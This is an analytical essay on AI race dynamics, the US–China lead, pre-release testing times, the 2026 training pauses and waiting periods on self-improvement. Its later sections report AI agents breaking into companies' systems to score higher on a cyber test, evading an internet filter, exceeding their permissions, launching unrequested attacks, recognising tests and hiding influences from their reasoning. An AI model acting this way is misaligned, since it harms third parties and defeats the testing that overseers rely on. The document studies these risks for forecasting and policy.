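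That last result counts only the payoffs of the teams in the race. It still holds when setbacks also hurt rivals, but a disaster with AGI could hurt people who never took part. In long races, the income from each round matters more than the prize. Careful teams and those that copy their rivals then do better than careless ones, as long as setbacks or discovery are likely enough.

Whether AI developers are in a short race depends partly on their own forecasts. A company that expects full automation of AI research in 2027 expects few more rounds of competition, so the forecast itself can discourage caution. Large revenues encourage caution, because a developer that already earns tens of billions of dollars a year has a lot to lose from a serious accident before anyone reaches AGI.

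### Company rules that depend on rivals

Two companies have written something like these strategies into their own rules. Since April 2025, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, which sets out how the company handles severe risks, has allowed it to adjust its safeguards if another frontier developer releases a high-risk system without comparable ones. OpenAI must first confirm that the risks have changed, announce the adjustment, and judge that it does not meaningfully increase the risk of severe harm. This resembles the strategy of copying a rival's last move, although the conditions make copying harder. It protects OpenAI from losing to a careless competitor, but one developer's lapse can lead others to weaken their safeguards too.

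In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy and dropped its promise to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Under the new policy, it would not pause unless it had a significant lead over its competitors. In the notation of the first model, s falls when Δ is small. The change is some evidence that developers reason roughly as the model assumes, although a written policy shows only what a company reserves the right to do.

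Anthropic has since accepted some delay even though it had no large lead. In November 2026 it postponed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called this "very substantial" in a race where American developers are rarely more than a few months apart, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). The resulting delay to dangerous capabilities may be much shorter. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, reports a modelled delay of only two or three days, because research continues in the meantime, though he thinks the true figure is a little higher. A company can therefore take some precautions without giving up much of its lead.

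A developer may also want to keep its lead so that it can influence other companies. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, argues that a responsible company can move others towards better practices, and that it has more influence when it is ahead. He concedes that being ahead also speeds up the field. Zvi Mowshowitz, writing on thezvi in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that this strategy leads other companies to race too, and that a company in second place could still set an example. If Mowshowitz is right, a leader has less reason to protect its position than Amodei suggests.

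### How far behind China is

American developers lead Chinese ones by more than they lead one another. In December 2026, ChinaTalk, a newsletter on China and technology, published an analysis of what would happen to Chinese AI if American companies slowed down. It starts from Epoch AI's finding that Chinese models have trailed the American frontier by about seven months on average. Other recent estimates are similar. Dan Wang gives six to nine months in Freedom Frequency's *America and China*, and Hindustan Times' *America's new chip controls will hit China's AI industry hard* gives about six. Many open-weight models, which anyone can download, come from China. Ahmed (2026) estimates in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* that open-weight models lag by three to six months, and says the gap could grow to nine.

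These figures mostly compare release dates. American companies often hold back their best models for months, while Chinese companies tend to release theirs quickly, so ChinaTalk would add about two months to its headline estimate of a six-to-seven-month American lead. The same lag also represents a larger gap in capability when progress is faster. If progress has doubled in speed, a seven-month lag now represents as much progress as a 14-month lag did before.

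Chinese developers would be further behind without fast-following, which means catching up by learning from a leader's models, methods or published results. ChinaTalk calls this drafting, after cyclists who save effort by riding behind someone else. Distillation is one form of fast-following. A follower can also wait a few months and buy the leader's training data and practice tasks for much less, or pick up methods from research posts, gossip and espionage.

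To estimate how much fast-following helps China, ChinaTalk uses the Institute for Progress's calculation that distillation closes about half of the gap. Leading American developers have about 16 times as much computing power as leading Chinese ones, which should put them about 13 months ahead on past trends. Distillation reduces that lead by about 6.5 months. ChinaTalk concludes that China would be 13 to 14 months behind without fast-following, and suspects that the true figure is higher because distillation is only one part of fast-following.

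The larger estimate depends heavily on the computing ratio. Sixteenfold is four doublings, so each doubling adds about 3.25 months. Freedom Frequency puts the American advantage at only sevenfold, which at the same rate would give a lead of nine months and leave only two or three months attributable to fast-following. The two ratios may not conflict, since one compares leading companies and the other whole countries. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* equates a tenfold advantage with one to two years, so how much time a doubling adds is also uncertain.

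The evidence on distillation is also thin. The institute calibrated its estimate partly on experiments that the Chinese developer DeepSeek ran with its R1 model. VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026) reports that Moonshot, another Chinese developer, denies that distillation produced the gains in its Kimi K3 model and credits design changes. Chinese companies might instead use their chips more efficiently. ChinaTalk doubts this, because developers with more chips can run more experiments and efficient methods also spread back to the United States.

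Recent American measures will test the estimate. Anthropic says early evidence suggests that its defences have cut the data available to distillers by 90% to 99%. OpenAI says testers trying to recover its models' hidden reasoning now succeed less than 1% of the time, down from 54%. If such defences hold, Chinese models should begin to fall further behind even without an American slowdown. But Anthropic expects attackers to find ways around them, and middlemen in China resell access to its models. Hiding a model's reasoning also doesn't hide the code it writes or the steps it takes on a customer's computer. Chinese models are closest to American ones in coding, according to ChinaTalk, and coding is the skill that matters most for automating AI research.

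A rule that took effect on 19 November limits Chinese companies' access to advanced chips in foreign data centres. Rented chips abroad provide nearly a quarter of China's computing supply, and smuggled chips another fifth, according to Institute for Progress figures cited by Hindustan Times. At 3.25 months per doubling, losing all the rented capacity would add a little over a month to China's lag, and losing both sources would add nearly three months. Individual companies could face much longer delays. If Moonshot lost all its computing power abroad, the time between its major releases could grow from about six months to more than a year, according to a person familiar with its operations cited by VOA. A flagship model needs many chips for one long run, and a company that can't assemble them may have to wait for new ones.

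### What an American slowdown would do to the gap

ChinaTalk distinguishes two kinds of slowdown. In the first, American companies keep developing models at the same pace but wait longer to release them. In the second, rules limit what goes into development, such as computing power or the use of AI in research.

A release delay also denies followers the models they learn from. In a simplified version of the argument, Chinese developers trail the newest public American model by f months, and would trail by L months if they worked alone. If American companies release every model d months later than they do now, the gap in capability becomes

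G = min(f + d, L),

and the gap that the public can see is G − d. The table uses f = 6.5 and L = 13.

| Extra delay before release | Gap in capability | Gap between public models |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6.5 months | 6.5 months |
| 3 months | 9.5 | 6.5 |
| 6 months | 12.5 | 6.5 |
| 9 months | 13 | 4 |
| 12 months | 13 | 1 |

If American companies delay releases by up to 6.5 months, Chinese releases are delayed too, and the American lead in unreleased models grows. With longer delays, Chinese developers would do better to rely on their own work, and the gap between public models shrinks. This fits ChinaTalk's conclusion that release delays would probably preserve the true gap and might widen it.

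The simplified version exaggerates the benefit of delaying release, because it assumes that followers learn only from released models. Thieves and departing employees can carry ideas out of a company before release. American companies would also lose revenue while they waited, although that money would not necessarily go to Chinese competitors. In a forecast of AGI, release delays mainly move the release date, unless the lost revenue slows research.

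Limits on American developers' inputs delay the capability date and reduce the American lead, because Chinese developers continue at their own pace. The lead shrinks less than one might expect, since each step in capability needs a multiple of the computing power of the last. Halving American developers' computing power would set them back one doubling, or 3.25 months. The remaining gap depends on how fast-following works. It would be about three months if fast-following always brings followers 6.5 months closer, and about five if it always recovers half of the leader's advantage. Cutting American computing power to a quarter would leave no gap in the first case and about three months in the second.

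Both calculations describe a single cut. A cap that held American computing power steady while China's kept growing would keep narrowing the gap. Restrictions on using AI in research could reduce the lead by more than the calculations imply, because METR's figures suggest that AI already speeds up progress at Anthropic by a factor of about 1.7. ChinaTalk judges that input limits would shrink the American lead without eliminating it. That seems reasonable for moderate limits lasting a few months, but it gives much less support to limits lasting years.

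### How much delay the lead allows

A law that bound every American developer could allow a longer delay than any one company could take alone, because the American lead over China is longer than any company's lead over its American rivals. Amodei treats the national lead as the upper limit on such a delay. In a passage quoted by Zilan Qian, a researcher at GovAI, he argues that if democracies slowed down by more than their lead, projects linked to the Chinese Communist Party would pull ahead. He says in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) that even an extra year or two before models reach critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk, if developers used the time for alignment.

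Amodei himself estimates, however, that American companies are rarely more than six to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. A delay of a year or two would use up that lead unless it grows or China slows down too. He wants talks with China about slowing down, though he expects compliance to be hard to verify, and tighter controls on chips and distillation to extend the lead. Sputnik's *Anthropic CEO’s China AI Curbs Draw Criticism as ‘Hostile’ and ‘Groundless’* (2026), from a Russian state outlet, quotes his belief that such measures could widen America's lead "significantly over the next 3-5 years".

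Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution points out in NDTV's *Trump Has Few Good Options To Slow China's Rise As AI Superpower* that China can respond to such controls by restricting exports of rare earths, and that American data centres need Chinese components. Measures that widen the lead may also make China less willing to join the talks.

The AI Futures Project thinks even a widened lead would be far too short. Lifland writes that making the risks very small would take many years of slowdown, because it will take more than a year or two to learn with high confidence how to align superintelligence. An agreement with China is therefore probably necessary. The group favors pausing AI research and development as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States is serious, and then negotiating. If talks failed and China seemed determined to race, the group would have American companies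 resume as slowly as they could without losing, while the United States tried to slow China down.

The two sides disagree more about how long safety work takes than about the size of the lead. Amodei proposes that developers wait 60 to 90 days before using a new frontier model to improve later ones. Lifland reports that this would delay SAR by a median of about two months and TED-AI by three and a half to five, both of which fit within a lead of six or seven months. The AI Futures Project's main plan involves years of delay, so a lead of that size is nearly irrelevant to it. The plan also has a weakness, because pausing during negotiations uses up the lead on which its fallback depends. If negotiations failed after six months, there could be little of that lead left.

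Both positions assume that China would continue if the United States slowed down alone. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) describes the game that advocates of racing have in mind. If neither country races, each gets a payoff of 3. If both race, each gets 2. If only one races, it gets 4 and the other gets 0. Each country therefore does better by racing, whatever the other does, although both would do better if neither raced than if both did.

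Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum reject these payoffs. They argue that racing sharply raises the risk of catastrophe for the winner as well, and that building AGI first may not allow a country to dominate the others. If that lowers the value of racing alone from 4 to below 3, a country does best to hold back when its rival does. Racing may still be the best response to a rival certain to race, but they find such certainty implausible and think that one country's racing makes the other more likely to race. Astral Codex Ten gives some support to this view by describing a Chinese strategy of accepting models that are one or two years behind and trying to win through applications such as robots and drones. China's developers may be more ambitious. When Elon Musk predicted that a Chinese company would match Anthropic's Fable model in early 2027, the head of the Chinese developer Z.ai answered that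 it "won't take that long".

Qian doubts that any measured lead will persuade Washington to slow down. When she asked people there "How far ahead is far ahead?", no one had a clear answer. In practice, she writes, the answer seems to be that a larger lead is always better. Benchmarks have shown China months behind for the past year, but people keep finding other reasons to think it is catching up, such as its engineers, electricity or data. She argues that these advantages matter little during a slowdown. For instance, China generates about twice as much electricity as the United States but lacks the advanced chips to use that power for computing. Also, of 100 leading AI researchers of Chinese origin who worked at American institutions in 2019, 87 were still at one in 2025.

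Companies also have reasons to maintain this fear. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* describes how technology companies have used the race with China since 2018 to argue against regulation and for military contracts. Qian relies largely on conversations and examples, which cannot show that no lead would ever be enough. But Amodei's rule only limits how long a delay can last for a given lead. It doesn't set the minimum lead needed to begin a delay, and he also wants the lead to be as large as possible. Until someone specifies that minimum, a forecaster has little reason to assume that a wider American lead would by itself produce a slowdown.

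## How long training and testing take before release

A developer that wants to use its lead to work on safety must do that work between planning a model and selling it. Some of it happens during validation, the stage from the end of training to a decision to use or release the model. The rest happens during training or after the first customers have access. The time from plan to release therefore depends on how long each stage takes and which stages overlap.

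### From plan to release

A developer may have to order computing power a year or so before it can train a model on it. In October 2025, for example, Anthropic announced a deal for up to one million of Google's AI chips, with more than a gigawatt of capacity due in 2026. The developer then pretrains the model, which gives it general knowledge and abilities. Later training, much of it reinforcement learning, teaches the model to follow instructions, reason through problems and use software tools.

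Staff can start using an early version of a model before the later stages of training end. Meanwhile, safety testers check whether the model could help with cyberattacks or biological weapons, and whether it stays within its instructions. Outside reviewers may examine the model or the developer's evidence about it. Many developers then give selected organisations access before the general public, partly so that defenders can prepare. In April 2026, for example, Mozilla used Claude Mythos Preview to look for security flaws in its Firefox browser and fixed a record 423 in a month, according to The Decoder.

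| Stage | Evidence on its length | What it can overlap with |
|---|---|---|
| Securing chips | A year or so for a very large order | Training of earlier models |
| Pretraining | Two to three months in published runs from 2024 | Testing of earlier models |
| Later training | Developers rarely publish it | Internal use, early safety tests |
| Internal use | Can go on for months before release | Later training, safety tests |
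| Safety tests | From a few days to about six months | Later training, internal use |
| Outside review | 11 weeks for METR's work at Anthropic | Internal use, sometimes release |
| Staged access | From days to months | Further testing |

A developer can have several models at different stages at once, so the time between releases can be shorter than the time each model takes. Suppose pretraining takes three months, later training two, and testing and staged access another three. Each model then takes eight months from the start of training to general release. But if the developer starts pretraining each model as soon as the previous one finishes pretraining, it can release a model every three months. An extra month of testing would delay every release by a month without making releases less frequent, unless the testing used chips or staff that the next model needed.

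### The longest sensible training run

A developer could get a more capable model by training for longer on the same chips. But training for years would be unwise, because a rival that started later could use better chips and algorithms and still finish first. *The Longest Training Run* (Sevilla, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2022) uses this argument to estimate how long a training run can be worthwhile.

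Suppose a developer wants the best model it can have by a fixed date. A dollar buys more useful computation each year, because chips and algorithms improve, and the combined growth rate is g. If the developer cannot change its chips or methods during the run, a run of L years has to use the technology available L years before the deadline. Its useful computation is therefore proportional to

L × e^(−gL).

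The first factor grows as the run gets longer, and the second shrinks because a longer run uses older technology. Their product is largest when L = 1/g, so faster progress makes the best run shorter.

| What improves | Growth rate g per year | Longest sensible run |
|---|---|---|
| Chips only, doubling in value for money every 2.5 years | 0.28 | 43 months |
| Chips, and algorithms that double in efficiency every 16 months | 0.80 | 15 months |
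| Chips, and algorithms that double every 8 months | 1.32 | 9 months |
| Chips, and algorithms that double every 4 months | 2.36 | 5 months |

Sevilla and colleagues concluded that training runs would probably stay below 14 or 15 months, which is close to the figure in the second row. The third row uses a later estimate from *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024), which found that the computation needed to reach a given level of performance had halved about every eight months. The last row assumes that AI-assisted research doubles that pace. Growing budgets shorten the best run length further, because a developer that waits can also buy more chips.

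A training run half as long as the best length still achieves 82% of the maximum useful computation, and one twice as long achieves 74%. Developers can therefore choose runs well below the limit to release more often without losing much computation, and they seem to do so. DeepSeek's figures for its 2024 model V3 imply 54 days of pretraining on 2,048 chips. Meta's figures for the largest Llama 3.1 model, also released in 2024, imply about 78 days if all 16,384 chips ran throughout.

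Evidence from 2026 is less direct. The Indian Express reported that Anthropic had been building Models 2, 3 and 4 in the six months before METR published its assessment. Anthropic finished Model 2 in July, so its training probably took no more than about three months. That estimate may not include pretraining, because a developer can make several models by training the same pretrained model further in different ways.

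The limit on training time matters for extrapolating capabilities because developers have increased training computation partly through longer runs. A developer that extends a run from three months to nine triples the computation it gets from the same chips, but tripling the length again wouldn't be useful. After that, growth has to come from more chips, better chips or better methods.

### How long finished models wait

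OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022 and released it about seven months later, in March 2023. By 2025, testing time seemed to have shrunk greatly. In April of that year, the Financial Times reported in *OpenAI slashes AI model safety testing time* that outside testers had been given six months with GPT-4, but some now had only days with new models. One person who had tested GPT-4 said some of its dangerous capabilities were discovered only two months into testing. OpenAI said it had made its evaluations more efficient, partly through automation.

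The waits before release in 2026 vary widely. The table's second column shows the date training ended where a source gives it, and otherwise the earliest date by which a working version clearly existed.

| Model | Finished, or working version | Release | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | August 2022 | 14 March 2023 | About 7 months |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Working version by March 2026 | 7 April 2026, to selected organisations | 1 to 5 weeks or more |
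| Anthropic's Model 2 | July 2026 | None by 5 November 2026 | At least 3 months |
| Anthropic's Model 3 | August to September 2026 | None by 5 November 2026 | At least 5 weeks |
| Anthropic's Model 4 | September to October 2026 | None by 5 November 2026 | At least 5 days |
| GPT-6 Astra | Working version by 7 August 2026 | From 3 September 2026, to selected organisations first | About 4 weeks or more |
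| GPT-6.1 Astra | Working version by 28 September 2026 | Planned for October 2026, then shelved | No release date |

The entries for Mythos and Astra are rough. METR evaluated an early version of Mythos in March, and Anthropic may have continued training it afterwards. Astra's date comes from Reuters' *OpenAI flags possible critical cybersecurity risk in upcoming model Astra* (2026), which reported that OpenAI said it could not rule out the highest risk level in its safety framework. On 1 September, OpenAI confirmed that the model had reached that level for cyberattacks. It began releasing the model two days later but limited its most advanced cyber capabilities to a small group. A severe finding in safety tests can therefore limit what customers may do with a model without delaying its release much.

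OpenAI dropped the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra after the model did not reliably stay within its permissions in internal tests, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026). Restricting who can use a model is a poor remedy for that problem, because the fault would also affect trusted customers.

These cases are too few and too mixed to establish a trend, but they show that the fall in testing times reported in 2025 was not permanent, and that a developer can now hold a model back for months. The length of a wait is also a poor measure of how much testing took place. A company may keep a model to itself because it is expensive to run, a release would help rivals copy it, or the company gains more by using it for its own research.

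### The pauses of 2026

OpenAI and Anthropic also paused training in the summer and autumn of 2026. The first pauses came after OpenAI agents broke into two companies' systems in July while trying to score higher on a cybersecurity test. One of the companies was Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the breach had forced his company to pause training.

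| Date in 2026 | Developer | What stopped | What continued |
|---|---|---|---|
| August | OpenAI | Reinforcement learning to prepare its latest models for release, for two weeks, and its largest planned reinforcement learning run, until 28 August | Preparations to release GPT-6 Astra |
| August | Anthropic | External cybersecurity evaluations and the riskier reinforcement learning tasks, for several weeks | Lower-risk training |
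| September | OpenAI | Training, evaluation and tool use with its most capable models | Work with less capable models |
| November to January | Anthropic | Pretraining of its next frontier model, for at least six weeks | Smaller-scale research, sales of current models |

OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) gives the dates of the company's August pause, and Heath's *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (2026) adds that the company moved resources to safety. The September pause was broader. The Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026) reports that an agent in a training run had got around a filter on internet access and questioned an outside chatbot. OpenAI set no end date and said it would resume once it was confident in additional safeguards.

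Anthropic described its August measures in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Fortune (2026) that such temporary changes were a good first step, but that the whole frontier needed predictable and verifiable pacing. He also thought companies still seemed to lack serious preventive controls. A company chose the scope and length of each of the first three pauses after something had gone wrong, so those pauses give forecasters little basis for predicting the next one.

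In November, Anthropic announced a planned pretraining delay to improve security and alignment. StanislavKrym (2026) quotes Dario Amodei in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* as saying that no safety or security incident, or credible concern about one, prompted the decision. Rojas (2026) reports in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* that current Claude models stayed on sale.

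During the delay, Anthropic has moved dozens of engineers from capabilities work to alignment, security and monitoring, and more than 100 others are following, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026). The company has fixed over 18,000 internal vulnerabilities and now trains sensitive models on isolated groups of chips, which makes the models harder to steal. It will extend the delay if security has not improved enough by January.

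One commenter under StanislavKrym's post asked whether this was a real pause, since Anthropic might have just finished pretraining one generation and been about to turn to later training anyway. The completion dates of Models 2 to 4 fit that suspicion, because the company had several new models to work on. Another commenter replied that staff would probably expose a sham. Moving more than 100 people off capabilities work is stronger evidence of a real sacrifice than the pause's six-week length, although outsiders can't check how much the move slows research.

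### Why testing may take longer

More capable models are more likely to recognise a test. Anthropic's system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5 (2025) reports that the model said it suspected it was being tested in about 13% of conversations with an automated tester. If a model behaves better when it suspects a test, its test results will make it look safer than it is in ordinary use.

A small calculation shows how this affects the amount of testing. If a model misbehaves in a fraction f of uses, testers need about 3/f independent trials without a failure before they can be 95% confident that the true rate is below f. Ruling out a rate of one in 1,000 takes about 3,000 trials. If the model also recognises a fraction a of the tests and behaves perfectly in those, the number rises to

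3 / (f × (1 − a)).

Testers need 30,000 trials for a model that recognises 90% of tests. If the model recognises all of them, no number of trials is enough, and they have to make the tests more realistic or find evidence inside the model. Either approach can take much longer than running more trials.

Common failures are easier to find than rare ones. The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026) reports results from the UK AI Security Institute's tests of an early version of GPT-6 Astra with OpenAI's cyber safeguards switched off. In 29.2% of simulated runs, the model carried out a complete, unrequested attack on targets outside its task, compared with 6.3% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. A test of 20 runs would almost certainly reveal this behaviour in Astra but would miss it in GPT-5.6 Sol about 27% of the time.

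Testers also read the reasoning a model writes out before it answers, but this is less useful when the text leaves out what influenced the answer. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen, Benton and colleagues put hints into questions and examined cases in which the hint had changed a model's answer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25% of those cases on average, and DeepSeek's R1 in 39%. If a developer penalises a model during training for writing about bad intentions, the model may learn to leave them out and still act on them. Testers then have to infer more from what the model does, which requires more trials and closer study of each one.

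Long tasks add a delay that money can't remove. A developer can run 300 copies of a test at once, but if the model takes two weeks to complete the task, the results still take two weeks. If the developer finds a fault, corrects it and tests again, three rounds take at least six weeks. Testers also need people to complete comparable tasks to set a standard of difficulty. If three people each complete 50 tasks that take a working month, the total is 24,000 hours, or 12 years of work for one person.

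METR could say only that Claude Mythos Preview's 50% time horizon was at least 16 hours, because the tasks METR used could not reliably measure longer horizons. In November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presented METR's newer tests of public models and warned that the capabilities most relevant to AI research were getting harder to measure.

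Outside reviews are slow for other reasons as well. METR's work at Anthropic took 11 weeks, during which the company finished training about two new models. The work also took up a good deal of Anthropic experts' time. In a passage thezvi quotes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, METR says the two employees it worked with most were probably those who knew most about measuring the acceleration at the company.

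A review may be out of date by the time it appears. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) came out on 5 November but assessed the models that Anthropic had on 15 July, just over 16 weeks earlier. METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from those models was low, but thought they might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold. A warning published that late cannot affect how a company uses its models in the meantime. Amodei's proposed legislation would address this by requiring risk assessments before each new training run and before internal use. Delays from these earlier checks could postpone when a capability is reached, as well as when the model is released.

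### Why testing may take less time

Automation is the main technical reason to expect shorter tests. AI systems can write test cases, simulate users and read thousands of transcripts overnight. They can also help build realistic settings that models are less likely to recognise as tests. If automated testers improve as quickly as the models they test, the number of trials may have little effect on how long testing takes. But they can't shorten a trial that has to run for two weeks, and a tester built from a similar model may miss the same faults as the model it tests.

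Companies also have commercial reasons to release models quickly. A model usually holds the top position on the Epoch Capabilities Index for about seven weeks, so one that waited seven months, as GPT-4 did, would probably be well behind its rivals at release. The company would also forgo revenue from the model during the wait. Companies do not always give in to this pressure. Anthropic disclosed its pretraining delay less than two weeks after listing its shares, and Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that the company has also paused model launches.

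Automation will probably shorten routine tests, but the hardest questions about a new model take longer to answer. The net effect on testing time will depend on how much evidence a developer demands before release. A company can always finish on time by accepting more uncertainty, so forecasters can't assume that harder testing will mean longer waits.

### Bostrom's case for a late pause

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026) argues that under many plausible assumptions it is best to move quickly to AGI and then pause briefly before deploying it fully. He considers only the interests of people alive today. Most of them will die within decades if nothing changes, and he expects that superintelligence could cure diseases and reverse ageing. He therefore compares developing it to having risky surgery for a fatal illness.

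His simplest model assumes that people have 40 years left on average without superintelligence and 1,400 with it. The second figure is what life expectancy would be if everyone kept the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old. If a launch kills everyone with probability x, it raises life expectancy when

(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40,

which holds for any x below about 97%. The result depends heavily on the gain in lifespan. If superintelligence raised the remaining 40 years only to 60, the highest acceptable risk would be 33%.

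Bostrom then lets the risk fall over time as safety research advances. Let m₀ be the yearly chance of death before a launch, m₁ the chance after a successful one, and P the current risk that a launch fails. Waiting is worthwhile as long as the yearly fall in P is greater than

m₀ × (1 − P) − m₁.

With the lifespans above, m₀ is 2.5% and m₁ is 0.07%. At a risk of 20%, another year of delay is worth it if safety work lowers the risk by more than 1.9 percentage points. The table applies this rule to a risk that falls by a constant proportion each year.

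| Initial risk | Falls 10% a year | Falls 50% a year | Falls 90% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | No delay | 7 months | 8 months |
| 20% | 8 months | 2.6 years | 15 months |
| 50% | 9.4 years | 3.9 years | 20 months |

For an initial risk of 20%, the recommended delay is longest when safety progress is moderately fast, because waiting achieves little if progress is very slow and soon brings most of its benefit if progress is very fast. Bostrom finds the same pattern and mostly recommends delays of less than ten years. Placing less value on future years favours a later launch, unless life after the launch would be much better than life now.

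The same rule explains why the pause should come late. At a 20% risk, a month of delay is worthwhile only if it lowers the risk by more than 0.16 percentage points. Suppose that safety work lowers the risk by 0.1 points a month before AGI exists, and by 1 point a month once researchers can study the real system. Delay is then worthwhile only after AGI exists, and only until progress slows.

People who accept this reasoning can still reject the short delays. With the smaller gain in lifespan, to 60 years, a 20% risk that falls by 10% a year justifies a delay of nearly 11 years instead of eight months. Counting future generations could make the delay much longer, because extinction would prevent all their lives. Bostrom leaves that perspective for later work but notes that his earlier research found it can justify very long delays.

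Leaving the pause until the end is also difficult in practice, because the developer would have to stop when its model was most valuable and rivals might be only weeks behind. Bostrom warns that a badly run pause could do more harm than good. He models launch as a single event at which the danger begins, but OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a test. A pause before deployment is therefore safe only if the developer can contain the model while studying it.

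## How delays inside a laboratory slow later models

A developer that keeps a finished model in-house to study it can also use it. A long wait before release loses the company sales and standing, but it need not delay AGI, because the company's researchers can have the model write code, run experiments and prepare data for the next one. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* quotes a post in which Amodei wrote that Anthropic held Mythos back from February to June 2026 (selected organisations had a preview in April). He thought Anthropic had probably given up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead" by doing so.

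ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* does not count release delays as pacing, since capabilities grow just as fast while the public waits. The delays affect later models indirectly, because the developer has less revenue to spend on chips and learns less from its customers. *AI Takeoff* (ronbodkin, 2026) quotes the writer Tom Reed, who argues that, outside coding, most of the data needed for superintelligence will come only from using AI throughout the economy. If Reed is right, a developer that holds its models back will find it harder to improve them.

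Keeping a new model out of the developer's own research slows later models much more directly, and the effect grows as AI does more of the research.

### How a lag slows growth

Let C(t) be the capability of a developer's best model at time t, and suppose that research advances in proportion to the capability of the model that does it. A waiting period of L years means that research at time t has to use the model from time t − L, so

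dC/dt = kC(t − L),

where k is the growth rate without a wait. To find the steady growth rate g with a wait, try C = e^(gt). The left side becomes g × e^(gt) and the right side k × e^(gt) × e^(−gL). Dividing both by e^(gt) leaves

g = k × e^(−gL).

Since g appears on both sides, one has to solve the equation numerically.

| Waiting period | Growth rate per year, k = 1 | Growth rate per year, k = 4 |
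|---|---|---|
| None | 1.00 | 4.00 |
| 14 days | 0.96 | 3.50 |
| 60 days | 0.87 | 2.61 |
| 3 months (L = 0.25) | 0.82 | 2.27 |
| 6 months | 0.70 | 1.71 |

A three-month wait cuts growth by 18% when k = 1 and by 43% when k = 4. The cut is larger when progress is faster because a three-month-old model is further behind the newest one. It has 82% of the newest model's capability when k = 1 and 57% when k = 4.

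The two cases differ less when the slowdown is measured in months. A tenfold rise in capability takes six months longer in the slow case (34 instead of 28) and five months longer in the fast one (12 instead of 7). As a rule of thumb, a short wait lengthens the schedule by the duration of the wait each time capability multiplies by about 2.7.

The equation has AI doing all the research. If AI does only a share a, and the wait leaves the rest untouched, the growth rate becomes

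g = k × (1 − a + a × e^(−gL)).

With k = 4 and a three-month wait, growth falls by 12% if AI does a fifth of the research, by 26% if it does half and by 43% if it does everything. The same wait therefore slows a developer more as AI does more of its research.

This illustration omits most of what makes AI research complicated. It has no chips, staff or separate models, only a smooth quantity C that nobody can measure. It also assumes that the developer doesn't adapt, although a company facing a 90-day wait could train models more often or get more out of its old ones.

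A constant k implies that better tools exactly offset the growing difficulty of finding new ideas, but they might do more than that. According to Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), the evidence suggests that feedback from automated research could outweigh diminishing returns. However, experiments also need chips, and if chips are the bottleneck, a better model speeds up research only a little, so delaying it barely slows later models. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) finds a good chance that this objection fails, though its author describes the work as rough.

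If feedback outweighs diminishing returns, a wait slows progress far more than the table suggests. Suppose that progress is proportional to the square of C, with C = 1 at the start and k = 1. Without a wait, C becomes infinite after exactly one year. With a three-month wait, C reaches only 2.9 by then and stays finite at every later date, because the next three months of research always depend on models that already exist. Real systems do not become infinite, but the example explains why people describe a waiting period as a speed limit.

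### Amodei's waiting period and Anthropic's experiment

In his essay of 30 November 2026, Amodei outlined a federal law with five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, independent evaluators working inside each company, a speed limit on self-improvement (the waiting period), and pacing of the frontier.

Its target is recursive self-improvement (RSI), the use of AI models to improve the next generation of models. Amodei regards this as a matter of degree. For years, developers have used their models to make calculations on chips more efficient and to write code that filters data. At the other extreme, which he calls full RSI, a model would build its successor without human intervention or understanding, and the successor would do the same. He believes AI can't yet do this but may be able to soon.

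The passage that Lifland reproduces suggests an initial wait of "perhaps 60 to 90 days" before a laboratory may use any frontier model with "significantly greater capabilities" to help improve later models. A qualified agency could extend the wait substantially.

Anthropic has voluntarily adopted a shorter version. For 14 days after it trains a model that advances the frontier, it will not use that model in research to develop later ones, according to CNA's *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI*. Alignment, security and safety work are exempt, so for two weeks Anthropic's safety researchers have a better model to work with than its capabilities researchers, a benefit separate from any delay. Amodei calls the rule an experiment. Anthropic has also delayed the full internal deployment of one frontier model.

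The details of such a rule determine how much it slows research. If the delay starts when training ends, a developer may by then have already used early versions of the model for weeks. A developer could also give its researchers a series of small improvements, none "significantly" better than the last.

A different definition closes the second gap. In *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags*, elifland and romeo (2026) describe a lag of X months, under which research may use only models no more capable than those the developer had trained X months before. (These are the forum names of Lifland and his colleague Romeo Dean.) The developer's research tools stay X months behind, however many small steps it takes. They also consider a freeze, which bars any model above a fixed level of capability from doing AI research.

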